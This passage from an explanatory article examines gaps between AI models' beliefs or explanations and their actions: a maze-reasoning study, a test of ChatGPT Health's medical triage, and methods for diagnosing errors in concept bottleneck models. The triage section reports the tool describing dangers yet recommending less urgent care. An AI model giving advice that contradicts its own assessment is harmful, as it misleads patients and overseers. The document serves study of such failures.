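Suppose the model assigns 80% probability to a cell where moving right is worth 1 and moving up 0, and 20% to a cell where the values are reversed. Moving right is then worth 0.8 on average and moving up 0.2. If the model moves up, R is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Someone who knew the cell could always get 1, so I is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the total loss is 0.8.

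Okcu and colleagues compared the moves that the model made when forced to choose immediately with those it made after reasoning.

| Average over all moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected loss, Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from uncertainty, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The belief-action gap fell by more than 40%, although the estimated beliefs became less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without giving the model a clearer picture of its situation.

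Both estimates are rough, however. In situations that the probes had not seen in training, they identified the model's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. I may therefore have risen because the probes read the location less well, not because the model was less sure of it. The inferred values predicted 29.2% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Part of the fall in R could come from this better fit. R also doesn't measure whether a move was good. A model that consistently headed for the wrong corner would have a small belief-action gap, because the researchers infer its values from its own moves.

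More direct evidence comes from asking the model about its surroundings as it reasoned, for example whether there was a wall to its left. In the decisions tested this way, its preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers to the six questions about its current situation changed in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. The model's preferred move therefore often changed without any detected change in its knowledge of its situation.

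The reasoning still influenced the move. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another and forced a choice, the model assigned a 60–67% probability to the move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning, and only 13–17% to the move it had originally made with that prompt. This is evidence that wrong moves in this maze do not generally happen because the reasoning had no effect on the action.

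In the three most striking cases, the model chose to move into a wall, although it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately about the same picture. It may have held this belief without using it to choose the move, or it may not have checked that wall until the question directed its attention there. These cases therefore don't show that the model had identified the obstacle before acting.

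### Medical explanations and the advice that followed

ChatGPT Health is a version of OpenAI's chatbot that gives medical guidance to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it in January 2026, the month it launched. The researchers wrote 60 case descriptions and submitted each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, which gave 960 responses. The tool had to explain the situation and then choose one of four lettered levels of urgency: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency room immediately. Three physicians had set the correct level for each case.

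In 52% of its responses to emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reported that in one case with signs of early respiratory failure, the tool described the danger in its explanation but advised the patient to wait.

The 52% figure is 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two conditions. The tool under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, but diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in only 5 of 32. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out this imbalance and added that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, because the variations hardly affected the results.

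Ramaswamy and colleagues had responded to earlier criticism by testing four textbook emergencies, including stroke and bacterial meningitis. The tool recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. Including these cases would lower the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%, but neither this rate nor the original one estimates how often the tool would fail in practice. Ranji argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test is performance in real triage, and that human clinicians currently do better there.

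Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their cases were complete and clearly written, so real users would probably get no better results. That is plausible for the asthma case, but the argument is hard to extend to emergencies in general because of the success with textbook emergencies.

The explanations only partly support the idea that the tool recognised the danger and ignored it. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with test results, a raised carbon dioxide level and a low peak flow (a measure of how fast a person can breathe out) pointed to impending respiratory failure. One explanation said that the condition "is unstable and needs prompt treatment". But all five asthma explanations quoted in the supplement treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and two said that the attack didn't appear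 immediately life-threatening. Those explanations underestimated the danger, and the advice was consistent with them.

The ketoacidosis case is a clearer example of a right diagnosis followed by the wrong action. Of the five quoted explanations, four named the condition and most warned that it could get worse. The test results met the criteria for emergency treatment, but the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. It again cited reassuring signs, such as the patient being alert and able to drink. The tool made all five errors when the prompt included test results, and it never under-triaged the patient in the 16 responses to prompts without them. Normal potassium and kidney results may have led the tool to judge the condition mild.

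The required answer format may also have caused some of the mismatch. There was no option between "within 24–48 hours" and the emergency room, so a tool could not select a same-day doctor's visit. A response that called for "prompt treatment" but selected the less urgent option could be a contradiction, or it could reflect the lack of a same-day option.

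## How to find out where a wrong decision came from

A diagnosis should check the record of the error before examining the model, because a sound judgement can look wrong when the answer format lacks the right option. Suppose a CBM classifies a bird as B, the label is A, and the displayed concepts all look right.

### Checking the record and the concepts

The first check is to read the model's raw output and look at the photograph again. If the output names A, the scoring program misread it. If the bird really is a B, the label is wrong. A sample of the decisions scored as right needs the same check, because bad labels can also hide errors. Correcting the scores of only the apparent errors makes the model look better than it is.

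Concept labels can be just as unreliable. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the datasets behind 123 papers on concept models. CUB, which 72 of the papers use, had all four problems they looked for: noisy labels, missing labels, subjective concepts and no clear practical use.

The next step is to check the concepts that matter for this bird, which are those that differ between A and B and those with a large weight in the head. A wrong concept may have caused the error, but the head might have predicted B even if that concept had been right. If all of these concepts are right, the error probably arose later in the model, although a right concept may still come from the wrong part of the picture.

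Average accuracy can't replace this check. Skirzyński and colleagues trained CBMs on drawings of robots and corrected their concept predictions using two sources, a simulated expert and a language model, each right about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections produced 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's produced only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Swapping only the two sources' answers about knees also swapped their gains.

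### Giving the head the true concepts

If replacing every score with its true value changes the decision to A, the scores probably caused the error. But in a soft model, replacing 0.7 with 1 changes the head's input even when the model correctly judged the concept present. A useful control is to round each of the model's own scores to 1 ("present") or 0 ("absent"). This changes none of the model's answers, so any change in the decision comes from losing the exact scores.

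Skirzyński and colleagues ran this control on a label-free CBM that had learned from CLIP's concept labels. Replacing its concept predictions with the true values lowered its accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on the robots that received corrections. Replacing them with its own rounded answers lowered it by 11.3 points, so most of the harm came from the replacement itself. A standard CBM with accurate labels lost no accuracy when given its own answers and gained 25.4 points when given the true values.

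If the decision is still B, the cause could be a missing concept, a bypass or a bad rule in the head. To test for a missing concept, a developer can train a separate classifier to predict the species from the true concepts alone, a baseline that Kalampalikis and colleagues also use as a sign of completeness. If the best such classifier also predicts B, the concepts probably don't distinguish this bird from species B. If it predicts A, the cause is more likely a bypass or a bad rule in the head. Noisy concept labels or a weak classifier can produce the same result as a missing concept, so trying several types of classifier can help.

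Without this comparison, it is easy to blame the head for errors caused by a missing concept. One of the robot CBMs was right 92.0% of the time after correction. The rule that determines a robot's type depends partly on its elbows, which are not on the concept list, and the published rule implies that no predictor without the elbows can be right more than about 93% of the time. The missing elbows therefore account for about seven of the eight percentage points of error, leaving about one for the head and for robots that the correction procedure skipped.

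### Looking for a bypass

When the head has a separate extra input, a developer can switch it off. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, do this by replacing the input's value for each photograph with the distribution of values across the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is

SIS = share of photographs on which the decision stays the same.

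A score of 60% means the extra input changed the decision on 40% of photographs. Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58–62% for such a score on 1,000 test cases, but the inequality they cite gives about 56–64%.

If switching off the extra input changes the decision from B to A, the bypass probably caused the error. But the decision may also have changed because the altered input was unfamiliar to the head. Kalampalikis and colleagues reduce this risk by switching the extra input off at random during training. A bypass also doesn't prove that a concept is missing. Debot and Marra point out that a linear head may need the extra input to express an exclusive-or rule even when the concepts are complete.

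The method also covers concept embedding models (CEMs), which Debot and Marra treat as having an extra input too. Another test is whether a separate classifier can reproduce the decisions from the displayed scores. Even if it can, the scores may contain leakage.

The last check is to hide the evidence for one concept, such as by blurring the beak. If the decision changes but the beak score barely does, information about the beak probably reached the classifier head other than through the beak score, though the blur may also have affected other scores. If neither changes, the model may have inferred the beak from the rest of the bird.

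### Reasoning steps and agents

The closest equivalent for a chain of thought is to alter a step and check whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the model can use that step, but neither result proves what produced the original answer. Generating the answer several times from the same unaltered steps can at least show whether the error happened by chance.

It helps to compare an agent with a reference policy that has the same information. If the reference also does badly, the task may have been too uncertain or the agent unlucky. If the reference does well and the agent's diagnosis was right, the agent probably went wrong in moving from diagnosis to action, unless the reference also had probabilities that the agent lacked. Deb and Krishnan note that a reference with access to hidden facts can't separate these cases, because its advantage combines the effects of the agent's missing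 information and its failure to act on the information it had.

Some reference policies show only that a goal can be reached. In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), a test of clinical agents, the reference policy follows a known sequence of steps. It reached the goal in all ten cases it was run on, in at most 38 actions. This proves that the goal was reachable within the action limit, but not that an agent could have worked out each step from what it had seen.

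### Sorting a hundred errors

Suppose a hard CBM also passes unnamed inputs to its head. In a test on 1,000 photographs, the scoring program marks 108 decisions as wrong. Eight of these were actually right but were marked wrong because of bad labels or misread outputs, which leaves 100 wrong decisions and 900 right ones. A developer gives the head the true concepts for each of the 100, then applies the later checks to the decisions that stay wrong.

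| Result with true concepts | A concept had been wrong | All concepts had been right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision becomes right | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| Still wrong, and the best predictor is wrong too: missing concept | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Still wrong, but right with the extra input off: bypass | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Still wrong with the extra input off, though the best predictor is right: head error | 4 | 18 | 22 |
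| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

A developer who checks the concepts first will report 54 concept errors, but correcting the concepts repairs only 34 decisions. The other 20 have a second fault, and the order of the checks determines which fault the developer reports.

| Way of counting | Concept errors | Missing concepts | Bypasses | Head errors | Two repairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fault found, concepts checked first | 54 | 16 | 12 | 18 | – |
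| First fault found, concepts checked last | 34 | 26 | 18 | 22 | – |
| Each repair tried alone | 34 | 16 | 12 | 18 | 20 |

Making the repairs one after another has the opposite bias. The concepts get credit for 34 errors if the developer repairs them first, but for 54 if the developer repairs them last. In *TIDE*, Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) found this problem in a standard tool for analysing programs that locate objects in photographs. Swapping the order of two repairs drastically changed how important each type of error seemed. They recommend starting every repair from the original model, as in the last row. The 20 errors that need two repairs then appear separately.

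A repair can also make correct decisions wrong. Suppose the best predictor that uses only the true concepts is wrong on 60 of the 900 photographs that the model got right. The model probably got those 60 right because of its extra input, so switching that input off would repair 12 errors but might create 60.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) reports this kind of harm in a system that captions photographs. People corrected one component's output at a time, and the system continued from the corrected output. In one case, they removed a wrongly detected computer from the list of objects, and the caption got worse. The language component gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it produced a caption about a person instead.

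### Results across six models

In CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues trained six models, three hard and three soft, with human concept labels on three datasets. PartImageNet has labels for 40 coarse parts, such as "quadruped head", across 158 classes. Pascal-Part has 89 parts and 20 classes.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Right decisions, hard models | Right decisions, soft models | Right decisions, ordinary network |
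|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 95–96%, one model 72% | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 98–99% | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 96–97%, one model 77% | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

On PartImageNet, a predictor given the true concepts is right only about 12% of the time. The hard models come close to that limit, so missing concepts explain most of their errors. The soft models have almost the same concept accuracy as the hard models, but they are right about six times as often as the predictor given the true concepts, so most of their correct decisions must depend on information beyond those concepts.

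The two exceptions, 72% and 77%, both come from the model with Almudévar and colleagues' information penalty. This model still made the most accurate decisions of the six on both datasets.

Alshami and colleagues tested grounding on CUB with synthetic birds that have one attribute swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in 28–34% of images. The researchers note that this is below chance, but models trained mostly on "absent" labels will tend to predict "absent" when uncertain. It is more telling that, despite this tendency, the models still marked the removed attribute as present in 39–50% of images.

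A second grounding test measured how much of a saliency map falls inside the part the concept names. With Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, the models scored 0.26–0.40 on CUB and 0.06–0.07 on Pascal-Part. An average Pascal-Part concept covers about 5% of the image, so a map that highlighted the whole image evenly would score almost as well. The scores and rankings also depend on the saliency method. Guided Grad-CAM gave 0.53–0.68 on CUB, and the models' rankings under Grad-CAM and a third method were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). The test is therefore good evidence that the models ground small parts weakly, but it is a poor way to choose between models.

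Hard models showed almost no leakage by the CTL measure. They also had higher purity, which measures how much better each true concept matches its closest predicted concept than any other. Giving concept errors more weight in training reduced the soft models' leakage on PartImageNet but hardly affected it on CUB.

Alshami and colleagues measured what they call output completeness by removing concepts from the head's input, most influential first, and averaging the accuracy across the removals. A low score means that the decision depends mostly on a few concepts, the property called compactness earlier. On CUB, hard models scored 0.07–0.09, the standard soft CBM 0.10 and the CEM 0.47, so the CEM's decisions depend on many more concepts.

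Hard models also seem to do best on PartImageNet, at about 0.01 against 0.06 for the standard CBM. But they start with only 9–10% of decisions right, so they can't score much higher. Relative to its starting accuracy, the standard CBM loses accuracy about as fast. It also scores 0.65 when the researchers add concepts back one by one, even though the true concepts support only 12% accuracy. The test therefore shows that the model's concept scores are enough to produce the decision, but it doesn't show that the named concepts are enough.

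Alshami and colleagues combine three of these measures into an "intervention risk":

risk = CTL + (1 − grounding score) + (1 − purity).

Soft models tend to be more accurate than hard models, sometimes much more, but they have a higher risk. The formula is a rough guide at best, because it doesn't include results from actual corrections and it depends on the saliency method.

### Tests with a known rule

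Skirzyński and colleagues set the rule in the robot test themselves, so they could vary the concept list and the quality of its labels while keeping the rule fixed.

In the incomplete list, six specific foot shapes replaced the concept "pointy feet". The training drawings contained only these six shapes, but the test drawings had ten. For a robot with an unfamiliar shape, all six concepts are correctly marked "absent", which leaves it unclear whether the robot's feet are pointy. After correction, the CBM was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. With "pointy feet" as a single concept, the figures were 91% and 93%.

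The table shows a CBM's accuracy for different lists and labels. An ordinary network reached 88%.

| Concept list | Source of training labels | No corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven concepts from the rule | True values | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Specific foot shapes | True values | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Specific foot shapes | CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | Automatic | 72.7% | 64.1% |

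Correcting concepts helped models trained on true labels and harmed those trained on automatic ones. A single run on photographs of 25 CUB species showed a similar pattern. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% for a CBM with human labels, but lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% for a label-free CBM.

Models with a bypass didn't make up for the missing foot concept, even though the CEM's vectors contained the information. A classifier trained on the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet identified whether the feet were pointy with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on familiar feet was only 30–90% accurate on the same robots, depending on the run. Finding information in a model's vectors therefore doesn't show that the model's head can use it.

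The robot test represents decision support, in which a model assists an expert who makes the final decision. The Sudoku test represents automation, in which the model labels some boards and passes the others to a person. The model must be right on 99% of the boards it labels. Work saved is the share of boards the model labels minus the average share of concepts that a person has to check.

Without any corrections, the standard CBM saved 79.8% of the work and the ordinary network saved 2.6%, although the ordinary network had been more accurate on robots. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that a CBM can learn each Sudoku condition separately, while the ordinary network has to learn the whole rule at once. The training set had only 600 boards, so more data might narrow the gap.

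Small concept errors also do more harm in Sudoku, because one wrong concept can make a valid board look invalid. Making the digits harder to read lowered concept accuracy from 97.5% to 92.3%, but raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from 25% to 59%. The work saved by the CBM fell to 58.8%.

Checking more concepts didn't always help. With the clearer digits, checking up to three concepts on each deferred board raised the work saved to 81.9%, while checking as many as needed lowered it to 74.5%. Even when every concept was correct, 41.6% of the deferred boards stayed deferred. The 27 concepts completely determine the answer, so the head caused these remaining deferrals. It gave boards that broke two conditions an average 89% probability of being valid.

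Leakage measures can fail to detect that a model bypasses its concepts. On the robots with specific foot shapes, the energy-based CBM scored 0.002 for CTL and zero for ICL, compared with 0.052 and 0.012 for the standard CBM. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that, until someone corrects a concept, the energy-based model predicts the robot's type directly from the image. A developer who chose the model with the lowest leakage scores would therefore get one whose displayed concepts played no part in its initial decisions.
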